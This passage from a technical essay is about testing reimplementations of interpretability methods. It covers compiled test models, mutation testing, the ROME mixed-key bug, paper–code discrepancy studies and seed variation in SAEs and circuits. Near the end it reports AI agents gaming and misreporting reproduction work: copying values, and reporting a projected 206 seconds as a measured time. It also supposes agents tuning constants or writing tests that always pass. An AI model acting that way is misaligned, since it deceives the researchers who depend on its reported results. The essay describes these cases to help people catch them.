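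The comparison has to cover the quantity a study reports. Li also put the predicted latents back into the model to test how well they predicted its preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. The margin graph's latents were closer to the true ones, but they predicted the change in preference less accurately than the usual method's latents did, so passing a test on latents would have been weak support for a claim about outputs.

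### Models with a known mechanism

Nobody knows the true mechanism of an ordinary language model, so one option is to build a model around a known mechanism. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights. Operations on single tokens become MLPs, operations that move information between tokens become attention heads, and each variable gets its own directions in the residual stream.

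One of their programs computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the text x, a, c, x, the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The compiled model has a residual stream of 14 numbers. Its first MLP writes a variable that records whether the current token is "x", and the second attention module averages that variable over the tokens so far. The first attention module and the last MLP do nothing.

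This gives a tester several known answers to check against. Code that reads the stream before the first MLP must find nothing along the "is x" variable's own direction, and code that reads just after that MLP must find the variable there. A method that credits components for changes to the stream must give zero to the two idle components. These tests would immediately expose an error of one layer, which many identity checks miss.

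The compiled models contain no LayerNorm, so they can't test any code that handles normalization, which was at fault in the OLMo-3 case and in several of the lens errors. Most of their weights are also zero (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024, *InterpBench*), so a method that works on them may fail on a trained model.

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained to follow known circuits. Eighty-five implement Tracr programs, and one implements a simplified version of the GPT-2 name circuit. The training repeatedly replaces a component's activation with the one it has on another input. The output must change as the program's would if the component belongs to the circuit, and must stay the same if the component is outside it. An earlier version of this training left out the second condition, and components outside the circuit still influenced the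 output.

Researchers test a circuit-finding method by having it score every connection and comparing the scores with the known circuit. The usual measure is the probability that a connection inside the circuit scores higher than one outside it. Gupta and colleagues evaluated five methods on 16 of the models. ACDC, which removes connections one by one and measures the effect, outperformed subnetwork probing applied to whole components (p ≈ 0.0004). Edge attribution patching did poorly, but its variant with integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

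A low score can thus mean a weak method rather than faulty code. A correct reimplementation of edge attribution patching may still score poorly on InterpBench. The test models may be part of the reason, since Gupta and colleagues noticed that the models' gradients were very small, which puts gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. The sensible comparison is with the published score for the same method on the same model.

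The answer key also depends on how the researcher disables components, as in the experiments by Miller and colleagues. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with averages, only components in the circuit mattered, but others also mattered when they used zeros. They say this may mean the circuits aren't entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zeros unreliable. Each InterpBench model is very small and performs a single task, so success there gives limited assurance about a large language model.

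### Breaking the code on purpose

A test that has never failed may be unable to fail. Software engineers check for this with mutation testing, in which they insert one bug into working code and run the tests. If no test fails, the tests have a gap.

Integrated gradients on f = x₁x₂ is small enough to show in full. The table uses the input (2, 3) with the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0). The code computes the averages exactly, except in the rows with start-of-step gradients.

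| Inserted bug | Sum from (0, 0); correct: 6 | Sum from (1, 0); correct: 6 | Values from (1, 0); correct: 1.5 and 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the gradient at the start of each of four steps | 4.5 | 5.25 | 1.13 and 4.13 |
| Do the same, then rescale to the correct total | 6 | 6 | 1.29 and 4.71 |
| Multiply by x instead of x − x′ | 6 | 7.5 | 3 and 4.5 |
| Move x₂ first, then x₁ | 6 | 6 | 3 and 3 |
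| Return the attributions in the wrong order | 6 | 6 | 4.5 and 1.5 |

Checking the sum of the attributions with a baseline of (0, 0) catches one of the five bugs. A zero baseline hides the bug of multiplying by x instead of x − x′, because the two are then equal. Adding a test with an uneven baseline takes no extra work. Comparing the individual values catches all five bugs.

Even that comparison can miss a bug, but the bug can suggest which test to add. Suppose the programmer changes the inputs one at a time, in both possible orders, and averages the results. This is the Shapley–Shubik method from economics, and it always agrees with integrated gradients on a product of two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give a function on which the two methods differ, the smaller of x₁ and x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole change of 1 to x₁,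 while the average over orders assigns 0.5 to each input.

The same exercise would have quickly shown that the OLMo-3 gate was too lenient. Multiplying every contribution by 3 is an obvious error, but it passes the gate's minimum of 0.90. Published bugs are good ones to insert because people have actually made them. For instance, a programmer testing ghost gradients could swap in exp(ReLU(z)) and learn that the test inputs need negative values.

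Some inserted changes pass the tests because they have no effect. Transposing a symmetric matrix does nothing, and neither does folding in decoder norms that all equal 1. When a change passes, the tester has to decide whether the tests missed a real bug or the change was harmless. Mutation testing also covers only mistakes that someone has thought of. If the programmer has misread the paper, the tests and the inserted bugs may all rest on the same misreading.

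### Passing the tests before the experiment

Tests are most useful when the code must pass them before a researcher sees any results. Otherwise it's tempting to look for bugs only when a result is disappointing. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) includes a set of tests used this way in a study of whether irrelevant details in physics problems affect a model's confidence.

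Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both run in TransformerLens, passed gates that tested whether activations could be read and patched and whether repeated runs gave the same numbers. The reported logit change from a patch was 30.55 in Qwen and 25.72 in Llama. Changes that large show that the patch took effect, but not that it was applied at the right layer. Getting the same numbers from repeated runs rules out unwanted randomness, but it doesn't catch most bugs, because they produce the same error every time.

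The third model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, ran with hand-written hooks. It was supposed to mark off its reasoning with special tags, but its answer to the validation prompt contained none, so Mishra and colleagues couldn't confirm their assumption about where the reasoning would appear. They recorded this as a caveat, never resolved it, and state that no result in the paper depends on the assumption.

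Another gap, which they don't discuss, is in the validation of DeepSeek. They write that they validated reading, patching and repeatability for every model, but for DeepSeek they list only checks of log probabilities and repeatability. They still report that a probe on DeepSeek's layer 44 scored 0.703, where chance is 0.5. That score depends on reading activations correctly, which the listed checks don't cover. Their main results concern Qwen and aren't affected. Because they published the checks for each model, readers can see that the DeepSeek score has less support.

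| Test | Code it exercises | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Patch a run with its own activations | Saving and writing activations | A patch that never takes effect; a wrong layer used consistently |
| Patch in another prompt's whole residual stream | Writing to every position and every text in a batch | A wrong layer number |
| Add a zero steering vector | The hook's addition and number format | A wrong direction, sign, layer or position |
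| Add an SAE's error back | Inserting the reconstruction | Any fault in the SAE itself |
| Sum the contributions | Gradients, step count and normalization | Credit given to the wrong input or component |
| Sum a graph's connections, with error nodes | Weights, frozen norms and biases | Poor transcoders |
| Finite differences | Derivatives | The wrong function; errors in later averaging |
| Rerun the model with the intervention | The whole approximation | Errors that both calculations share |
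| Tracr models | Layer and position labels | All normalization errors |
| InterpBench models | The whole circuit search | Small bugs; failures that appear only in large models |
| Deliberately inserted bugs | The tests themselves | Mistakes that nobody thought to insert |

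## Does the authors' code settle what the method is?

When a method's authors have released their code, a programmer can compare a rewrite with it number by number. This catches errors that many other tests miss, such as reading the wrong layer, because the reference code already specifies those details. But if the reference code contains a mistake, a rewrite can pass the comparison only if it contains the same mistake.

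### Comparing a rewrite with the reference code

To compare a rewrite with the reference code, the programmer first runs the reference code on a few fixed inputs, using the library versions that its authors used. The programmer saves the inputs, the outputs and the main intermediate values to a file, along with anything random, such as sampled prompts. Tests of the rewrite can then load this file, so nobody needs to keep the old libraries installed.

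A link to a repository doesn't identify which version of the code was used, because repositories change. The programmer should also record the commit, a saved state of the repository with its own identifier. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that rerun published machine-learning experiments, gives an example from a project called HELIX. The released code had a different architecture from the one in the paper. One agent restored the paper's architecture by hand but kept the released batch size and learning rate. Another agent later took its settings from a revision of the repository that matched the paper, and its results agreed with the published ones.

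Test inputs should be small but awkward, such as two texts of different lengths in one batch. The models can be small too. TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Creation Guide* recommends testing an adapter on up to five of the smallest models that use the architecture, because some errors appear only at certain sizes.

If the final outputs differ, the programmer looks for the first intermediate value that differs. The error lies between that value and the last one that matched, and later differences may only result from it. For a lens, the programmer would compare the token numbers first, then the residual stream, the normalized vector and the scores.

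*Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (Tran and Dang, 2026) applies the same idea to two programs that fine-tune a language model. Tran and Dang compare the arithmetic, the loaded weights, the exact tokens, and the loss during training, in that order. Before training, both programs computed a loss of 3.672389 on the same test data. Tran and Dang call this comparison the useful check that requires the least work, since it takes minutes and needs no second training run.

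### How ROME changes a fact

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) is the best-documented case of reference code that didn't match its paper. Meng and colleagues introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find where a model retrieves a fact. ROME then changes the fact by editing an MLP there.

The MLP has two linear layers, and ROME treats the second as a lookup table. The input to this layer is a *key*, a vector that represents the subject, such as "United States". The output is a *value*, a vector from which later layers can produce the answer. To insert a new president, ROME searches for a value v that makes the model give the new name. It then changes the layer's weights W so that the key k leads to v:

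Ŵ = W + (v − Wk) · kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

C is a fixed matrix computed in advance from many other keys. The change has rank one because it is a single column multiplied by a single row. Multiplying Ŵ by k turns the fraction into 1, which leaves Wk + (v − Wk) = v, as intended.

The edit should also work when other text comes before the prompt. ROME therefore puts several random prefixes in front, such as "He is a.", and averages the resulting keys. Let k be this averaged key and k° the key from the prompt with no prefix. The equation in the paper uses k everywhere, but the released code mixed the two:

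Ŵ = W + (v − Wk°) · kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k°).

In this version, multiplying Ŵ by a key also gives exactly v, but the key is k°, which is the wrong one. The edit therefore works on the prompt without a prefix. The usual test of whether an edit succeeded uses that prompt, so it couldn't reveal the mistake.

When both keys in the denominator are the same, kᵀC⁻¹k is a kind of squared length, so it is positive and gets close to zero only if the key is tiny. With two different keys, the product can be close to zero even when both are long, because they may be nearly perpendicular. Dividing by it then makes the weight change very large.

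Suppose the layer has two inputs and one output, its weights start at zero, C is the identity matrix, the target v is 1, and the averaged key k is (2, 1).

| Formula | Unprefixed key k° | Denominator | New weights | Output for k° | Output for k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | (2, 0) | 5 | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.8 | 1 |
| Released code | (2, 0) | 4 | (0.5, 0.25) | 1 | 1.25 |
| Paper | (−1, 2.1) | 5 | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.02 | 1 |
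| Released code | (−1, 2.1) | 0.1 | (20, 10) | 1 | 50 |

In the last row, the edit gives exactly the right output for k°, but the new weights are 50 times as large as they should be, and they also apply to every other input the model processes.

An exactness test would have caught the mistake on an ordinary fact, because the paper's formula guarantees that Ŵk equals v, and in the second row the released code gives 1.25 instead of 1. Comparing intermediate values would have shown the cause, since the averaged keys match but the denominators, 5 and 4, don't. A test with a single empty prefix would have missed the mistake, because k and k° are then the same.

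### How researchers found the mistake

Researchers who used ROME noticed that, in a few cases, a single edit ruined the model. The edited model might repeat one word endlessly, fail at unrelated tasks and be impossible to edit again. The researchers called these "disabling edits" and treated them as a limitation of the method, which seemed unable to edit certain facts safely.

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), a different team from the one behind InterpBench, were the first to publish the cause, in *Rebuilding ROME*. They made thousands of single edits, and some changed the weights far more than the rest. They studied ROME's mathematics at length and found no reason for such large changes, then turned to the code and found the mixed keys.

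Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) independently found the same mistake and measured its effect in *The Fall of ROME*. In the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, the denominator averaged 12.78 for normal edits and 0.04 for edits that caused a collapse, while the numerators differed by less than a factor of two. The worst single edit raised GPT-J's perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well, from 49 to 25,909. When they used the averaged key everywhere, in a version they call C-ROME, the highest perplexity after edits to the same facts was 52.

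They could also explain why most facts were safe to edit. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the harmful edits had a one-word subject at the very start of the prompt. The first token can attend only to itself, and its activations differ considerably from those of later tokens. Adding a prefix therefore replaces the subject's unusual first-token key with an ordinary one, a much larger change than for a subject in the middle of a sentence.

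Two further tests support this explanation. When Yang and colleagues put random text before the harmful prompts, the unusual keys became ordinary. Llama 2 does not collapse on these facts because its tokenizer adds a BOS token, so the subject is never first. It does collapse if that token is missing. Llama 2 has 21 harmful cases of its own, out of 21,919 facts, and their cause is still unknown.

Gupta and colleagues compared three versions of ROME on 5,000 facts in GPT-J. The first is the released code. The second, r-ROME, uses the averaged key everywhere, as intended in the paper, so it has the same formula as C-ROME. The third, p-ROME, uses the unprefixed key everywhere. In one test they made each edit on a fresh copy of the model, and in the other they made all 5,000 edits in sequence on one copy. The columns give the share of cases in which the edit succeeded, the share in which it also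 worked on a paraphrase, and the share in which it left a neighbouring fact unchanged. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three shares.

| Version | Edits | Success | Paraphrase | Neighbouring facts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released ROME | Separate | 99.92 | 96.29 | 75.80 | 89.32 |
| r-ROME | Separate | 99.74 | 99.09 | 80.62 | 92.22 |
| p-ROME | Separate | 99.90 | 97.04 | 80.00 | 91.42 |
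| Released ROME | In sequence | 62.43 | 59.12 | 52.05 | 57.53 |
| r-ROME | In sequence | 97.92 | 96.23 | 59.52 | 80.20 |
| p-ROME | In sequence | 99.94 | 94.05 | 52.57 | 75.64 |

When edits are made separately, the released code scores well. An edit that wrecks the model affects only one case in the average, and it may even count as a success. On GPT-2 XL, the released code scored slightly higher than r-ROME, 89.35 against 89.18, so anyone choosing between the two versions by this benchmark would have kept the mistake. Sequential edits expose the mistake because one harmful edit damages the model for all the others.

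p-ROME matches neither the paper nor the released code, yet it avoids the collapse as well. The trouble therefore came from mixing the keys, and either key is safe if the code uses it throughout.

C-ROME prevents the collapses but often fails to edit the facts that had caused them. Yang and colleagues found that these edits succeeded in only 5 percent of cases in GPT-2 XL and 31 percent in GPT-J. They fail because, as in the third row of the worked example, the weights are harmless but the output for the unprefixed key is 0.02 instead of 1. Adding a random prefix to the test prompt raised success to 100 percent in both models, though the edits still worked on only 17 percent of paraphrases in GPT-2 XL and 33 percent in GPT-J.

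The researchers who blamed the method were partly right. ROME does have trouble with subjects at the start of a prompt, but the released code made those edits ruin the model instead of just failing. Long sequences of edits still degrade the model under r-ROME, though gradually. The mixed keys can't be causing that decline, so it is probably a limitation of the method itself.

### How often do papers and code disagree?

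Nobody has measured how often interpretability papers differ from their code, but two broader studies of computational research give some idea. *SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collected known discrepancies between papers and code to test whether language models could find them. It counts only mismatches that change the method, experiment or mathematics in the paper, and excludes ordinary bugs, default settings that a user can change, and routine engineering details. ROME's mixed keys would count because the code contradicts an equation in the paper.

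The real cases came from 10,636 problem reports that users had filed in 1,890 code repositories and from 171 reports by researchers who had tried to reproduce a paper. Language models picked out candidates, and Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked them by hand. After a final check by two models, 92 discrepancies in 72 papers remained. The collection could include only cases that someone had noticed and written down, so this count doesn't show how common discrepancies are. GPT-5 created 543 artificial cases by altering the code of other papers.

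Each of 22 models received a paper with its code and had to list the discrepancies between the two. The best two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7 percent of the real ones. Newer models may well do better. The hardest cases were steps that appear in the code but not in the paper, because any repository contains many details that a paper doesn't need to mention. The models also found fewer discrepancies when the paper and code were long.

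False alarms were less of a problem. Baumgärtner and Gurevych examined 224 discrepancies that the models had reported but that were not in their collection, from 20 papers in fields they knew well. Of those reported by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 94 percent were real, compared with 86 percent for GPT-5 and 67 percent for the smaller GPT-OSS 20B. After they added the new cases and removed minor ones, the 20 papers had 129 discrepancies in total, and none of the three models had found more than 56 percent of them. A discrepancy reported by a good model is therefore worth checking, but a model reporting none is weak evidence that the code matches the paper.

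Wang and colleagues used a sample that was closer to random. Of the 742 spotlight papers at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, 241 had code and weren't purely theoretical. The team drew 50 of these at random and kept the 36 whose experiments they could attempt to run. A separate analysis with AI agents found 238 contradictions between paper and code, which affected 669 of the measurements under study. It counted a contradiction only when the code conflicted with an explicit statement in the paper, so it left out steps that the paper didn't mention. In one project, the learning rate was 0.0001 in the paper and 0.001 in the code.

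That works out at six or seven contradictions per paper, about the same as in the 20 papers Baumgärtner and Gurevych examined. The match may be a coincidence, because the two studies count different things. No human validated the 238 findings, and Wang and colleagues didn't test how much each one changed the results. Even if half of the findings are wrong, the sample would still average about three contradictions per paper.

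### Paper or code as the specification

*Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) argues that a method's paper should take precedence over its code. The paper presents the idea and the reasons for it, and the code has to support that idea faithfully. ROME is a good example because its paper derives the equation from the requirement that the key must lead to the new value, so anyone can check which version meets that requirement. Wang and colleagues apply the same rule by having their agents use the paper's settings whenever the code conflicts with them.

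But the paper can't settle everything. Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that some details appear only in the code because of page limits. Papers also contain misprints, such as those in Anthropic's JumpReLU recipe and the printed formula for attribution graphs. Wang and colleagues list typographical errors in papers as one cause of the failures that remained in their experiments.

The released code may not be the version that produced the published numbers, though the usual argument for relying on it is that it did. In one project that Wang and colleagues examined, the released code gave all 10,000 validation images the same label. An agent that used it measured a loss of 8.898, but with the correct labels the loss was 2.288, close to the 2.303 in the project's paper. The project's authors must have used different code or arranged their image files differently.

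Which source should take priority depends on what the programmer wants to know. A programmer who wants to know what the original ROME experiments measured needs the released code, including its mistake, because those results describe that version. Testing whether the idea works requires r-ROME. Where the paper derives its formula, the derivation is the most reliable source, because checking against it can reveal both a bug in the code and a misprint in the paper.

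Many choices, such as the J-lens's target layer, have no derivation. For these, it's best to run both versions, give them different names and report how much their results differ. Gupta and colleagues did this with r-ROME and p-ROME, so readers can tell which version produced a given score.

The order also affects how to interpret a parity test. If someone had implemented ROME correctly from the paper in 2023, their code would have failed a comparison with the released version. They might then have copied the mistake into their own code, thinking they were fixing a bug. A mismatch with the reference code doesn't show which program is right, so the programmer still has to find out.

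### When agreement is weak evidence

Matching results from two programs can confirm only the code they don't share. If two editing libraries had both copied ROME's update from the released code, their results would match exactly, even when the edits ruined the model.

Tran and Dang's study shows how much depends on what the programs share. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on 168,574 medical questions and answers, once with PyTorch and once with numbat, a framework they had written from scratch in the programming language Zig. They also wrote separate programs in six languages that called numbat for the arithmetic.

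They distinguish three kinds of independence. PyTorch and numbat have *stack independence*, because their arithmetic code is separate. Two training loops written separately on top of numbat have only *orchestration independence*. Programs in different languages add *runtime independence*, because the languages manage memory and threads differently. An error in numbat's multiplication would affect all six programs equally, so their agreement can't show whether the multiplication is right.

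The losses from PyTorch and numbat differed by 0.134 percent on average over 42 comparisons during training. Tran and Dang also found 17 faults that they had missed while working on one implementation at a time. In the most damaging one, the program had put the training examples into a generic chat format instead of the one Qwen3 expects. Correcting this changed the loss by 0.15, compared with 0.0003 for correcting two arithmetic errors.

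This fault showed up because the two programs prepared the text separately. If they had used the same function, both could have had the wrong format and their losses could still have agreed closely. The same could happen to two probes that read a chat model's activations through the same data loader.

The study used only one small model and one random seed, and Tran and Dang never measured how much two runs of the same program would differ. That makes it hard to judge how good an agreement of 0.134 percent is. They also relied on their development records to reconstruct which check had exposed which fault. To measure this properly, they would have to put each fault back and run every check again, much as in the mutation tests described earlier.

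Separately written programs can contain the same mistake. Tran and Dang cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, which found that programmers who worked independently made correlated errors. Two people can misread an ambiguous sentence in a paper in the same way, and their programs will then agree.

Before counting a second implementation as support for the first, it helps to list what the two share: the model code, the text preparation, the method's own code and the document that both programmers worked from. Many interpretability tools share at least the model code. If two lenses both read a model through TransformerBridge, for instance, their agreement can't confirm that TransformerBridge returns the right activations. Comparing them is still useful for checking the steps that each lens adds.

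### Rewrites by AI coding agents

AI agents make it easy to write a second implementation, and maintainers have started to rely on them. Larson plans a tool that would use Claude to draft TransformerLens adapters, starting from just the name of a Hugging Face architecture, and the eventual goal may be to automate the whole process. Larson gave no figures for the drafts' accuracy. Contributors have since added many adapters written with Claude's help.

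Adapters are a good task for AI because the original model supplies the correct numbers to check against. They still need care where they repeat a calculation instead of calling the original code. The TransformerLens guide lists several mistakes that can occur there, including steps in the wrong order, a softmax computed at the wrong precision, and mishandled special cases that apply only under certain conditions. A comparison on ordinary inputs may never trigger those special cases. The guide also warns against tests that replace part of the program with a stand-in and then check only that the stand-in returns the value it was given. Such tests always pass, and an agent that writes both the code and the tests can produce many of them.

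Evidence on rewrites from a paper alone is less encouraging. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite Edward Raff's attempt to reimplement 255 papers without looking at the authors' code. He succeeded with 63.5 percent, counting a success when he confirmed at least three quarters of a paper's claims. They also cite Paper2Code, a system of AI agents that writes code from papers, which replicated roughly 45 percent on a public benchmark. The papers and scoring differed, so these figures don't show that people are better at the task. Newer agents may also have improved on Paper2Code's result.

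Running existing code is easier than rewriting it, but it can still fail to reproduce published results. Wang and colleagues had four models try to reproduce 1,029 published measurements using the accompanying paper and released code, which the models could repair. Success rates ranged from 67.6 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 89.2 percent for Claude Opus 5. When given repaired code, a working environment, launch scripts and a written guide from an earlier attempt, all four models scored above 90 percent. Much of the difficulty therefore came from missing information that the authors could have supplied.

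Neither benchmark is about interpretability, where the only evidence is from single cases, such as Nanda's finding that an agent could rebuild the J-lens fairly well from an advance draft. A success rate for whole experiments also reveals little about silent mismatches, because a program can produce the right score while using the wrong layer or the wrong key.

Matching numbers are weaker evidence when an agent knows which numbers it is supposed to get. The agents in the study by Wang and colleagues could see the published results. Two AI auditors, Codex and Claude, examined how the agents had obtained their own results. Codex rejected 330 of the 3,473 numerical matches that agents had produced from the released code, or 9.5 percent, for faults such as copying a value or computing the wrong statistic. Claude rejected 4.7 percent. Human reviewers checked 409 of the outcomes and found 33 invalid,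 of which Codex had caught 26 and Claude 20.

In one case, an agent had to measure how long a stage of training took. It measured 32.5 seconds on part of the data but reported 206 seconds, a projection for the full dataset. Both times were within the accepted range, so a reviewer could not have detected the substitution from the number alone.

An agent that rewrites an interpretability method could go wrong in the same way if it can read the stored outputs it has to match. For example, it might adjust a scaling constant until the test passes. The researcher can guard against this by hiding some of the stored inputs and outputs from the agent and comparing intermediate values as well as final ones.

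Having a second agent rewrite the code is a weaker check than it seems, especially if both agents use the same model, because they may misread the paper in the same way or reproduce the original code from training. When Baumgärtner and Gurevych gave models the code without the paper, the models still found about half as many real discrepancies as they had with the paper, probably because some repositories summarize the paper and because the models had seen the papers in training. An agent told to write ROME from the paper's equation might also reproduce the released version, including its mixed keys. Checking that Ŵk equals v would catch that error regardless of which agent wrote the code.

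## When two results differ, how can one tell a bug from a finding?

Suppose a published method attributes most of a model's behaviour to one attention head, and a reimplementation attributes it to ten. Either program may have a bug, as ROME's original code did. The two may also use different settings, or results may vary this much from run to run. If the reimplementation was run on a different model, the original finding may not hold there.

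The first thing to check is whether the results conflict at all. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats a mismatch between what a study measures and what it claims as a separate kind of failure. For example, the J-lens's poor next-token score on GPT-2 matched a weakness reported in the original paper, but it looked like a failed replication.

If the results do conflict, each explanation predicts something different:

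| Explanation | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Bug in the new code | The reference code gives the published result, and the new code breaks an equality that the method guarantees |
| Bug in the old code | The reference code gives the published result but breaks such an equality |
| Unstated choice | Both programs pass their tests, and changing one setting turns one result into the other |
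| Ordinary variation | Repeated runs of one program differ by as much as the two programs do |
| Claim that fails on the new model or data | Both programs agree with each other on the old model and on the new one, but the result changes between models |

More than one explanation can be true. To judge whether a difference is ordinary variation, a researcher needs to know how much two correct runs usually differ, and for some methods they differ by a surprising amount.

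### How much do correct SAE runs differ?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the output of one MLP in Pythia 160M. They used the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed for the initial weights.

The order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose matched latents between SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one SAE with exactly one in the other to maximize total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. A latent counted as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42 percent of the 32,768 latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent.

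Adding seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The overlap rose with longer training, fell with more latents, and was higher for ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found more than 90 percent of latents shared. A researcher who switched from ReLU to TopK and saw the overlap drop sharply could easily mistake the drop for a bug.

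Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each latent reappears under a new seed. The average was about 75 percent, but many latents reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. The average isn't directly comparable with the 42 percent figure, because they used a different model and compared only decoder vectors.

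Separating stable latents from unstable ones gives a better test of a retrained SAE than overall overlap does. Suppose 8,000 latents each reappear in at least 95 percent of runs of the reference code. Another run should then contain about 7,600 of them or more. If an SAE from the new code contains only 5,000, the seed is a poor explanation. Missing unstable latents mean much less, because removing them hardly affected how well the SAE rebuilt activations. Together, the unstable latents also covered much the same part of the activation space under every seed, although the runs divided that space differently.

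Similar reconstruction scores don't show that two SAEs have the same latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. On Gemma 2 2B, training on 5 million tokens made reconstruction only modestly worse, but just 2 percent of one SAE's latents closely matched the reference. At 50 million tokens, 29 percent did. A faulty data loader that discarded 99 percent of the activations could therefore leave the reconstruction score looking almost normal.

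Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the latents should match under four conditions. Both runs must minimize the same objective on activations prepared in the same way, both must have enough data, training must approach the best solution, and that solution must be unique apart from the order of the latents. A bug can break the first condition, but correct code often fails to meet the last two. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the many local optima in SAE training, which are solutions that no small change improves.

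A programmer can remove most of this variation by copying the reference code's initial weights and feeding both programs the same batches. After one training step, the weights should agree to within rounding error. This is a good way to check the code, but it can't show whether the finding would hold from a different start. According to Paulo and Belrose, every SAE in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so an earlier study that matched latents between neighbouring layers probably succeeded partly because of the shared seed.

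Even when latents from two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) match closely in direction, removing them may affect the model differently. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a latent's contribution from a vision model, separately removed that of its match from an SAE trained from another seed, and compared the effects on the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two effects was at most a quarter of the first effect's squared size. Between 12 and 70 percent of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and SAE size. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or used an SAE whose decoder had stayed random.

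Li also tested the comparison on deliberately altered copies. One copy kept every decoder vector but attached the encoder vectors to the wrong latents, as a faulty loading script might. Each matched pair still had a decoder similarity of exactly 1, so comparing only decoder vectors would have made this broken SAE look like a perfect reproduction. None of the pairs passed the output test.

### How much do circuits differ?

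Circuit-finding programs typically score each connection by how much the output changes when that connection carries an activation from a different prompt. They keep the connections with the highest average scores over many prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how stable the resulting circuits are on three standard tasks, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B.

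In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact score across prompts was often about half the mean. With edge attribution patching, a fast approximation, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 100 independent prompts would reduce this variation to roughly 5 and 10 percent of the mean, respectively, but even a small change in score can move a borderline connection in or out of the circuit.

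Méloux and colleagues then repeated the whole search on 100 bootstrap samples, each drawn at random from the original prompts with repeats allowed. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average over all models and tasks was 0.561, which for two circuits of 20 connections each means about 14 shared. The overlap was 0.790 with new prompts from the same source and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. The bootstrap figure may be lower because each sample leaves out about 37 percent of the prompts.

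Changing the settings had a much larger effect. On Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, two configurations of one method found circuits of 28 and 10 connections for a task about comparing years. The circuits shared three connections, an overlap of 0.086. Their difference in size limited the possible overlap to 0.36, but three shared connections is still very few. The circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 19 and 20 percent of prompts, so comparing only these error rates would have made the two configurations appear to agree.

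A researcher can compare a mismatch with these figures. If circuits from the reference code overlap with one another by 0.56 under resampling, and the new code's circuit overlaps with them by 0.55, the mismatch needs no explanation. An overlap of 0.2 would need one, and different settings are a more obvious explanation than chance.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average bootstrap overlap exceeds 0.8, and the average they measured is well below that. However, they studied only one family of approximations on simple tasks. Their index also weights trivial and vital connections equally, so circuits with low overlap could still share a stable core.

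### Plausible results from random networks

Correct runs can give different results, but whether the new result looks sensible is not a reliable test for a bug, as the probe on random weights described earlier illustrates. Two studies measured how well SAEs score when the model or part of the SAE has random weights.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the trained models, two versions with re-randomized weights, and the models before any training. A language model explained each sampled latent and then used that explanation to judge which highlighted tokens had activated the latent.

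On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. A control that replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise scored near chance. The random networks probably did well because they still process the same token similarly each time, so an SAE can find latents that respond to single words and are easy to describe.

So a program that failed to load the trained weights could produce well-explained latents. A quick check of the model's next-token loss would expose the failure, because a random model predicts text very badly. Heap and colleagues also found that latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens in trained models but stayed tied to one or a few in random models, a difference the interpretability score didn't reflect. The score separated trained from random models better when the models were small. Heap and colleagues argue that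 a high average score can't show that SAEs learned something from training, but they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from it.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a trained language model but fixed the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values, or let the decoder vectors move only slightly from them. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of whether a few latents could reveal a concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's knowledge. A bug that stopped part of an SAE from training might therefore lower a score by only a few hundredths of a point, which a researcher could attribute to the random seed.

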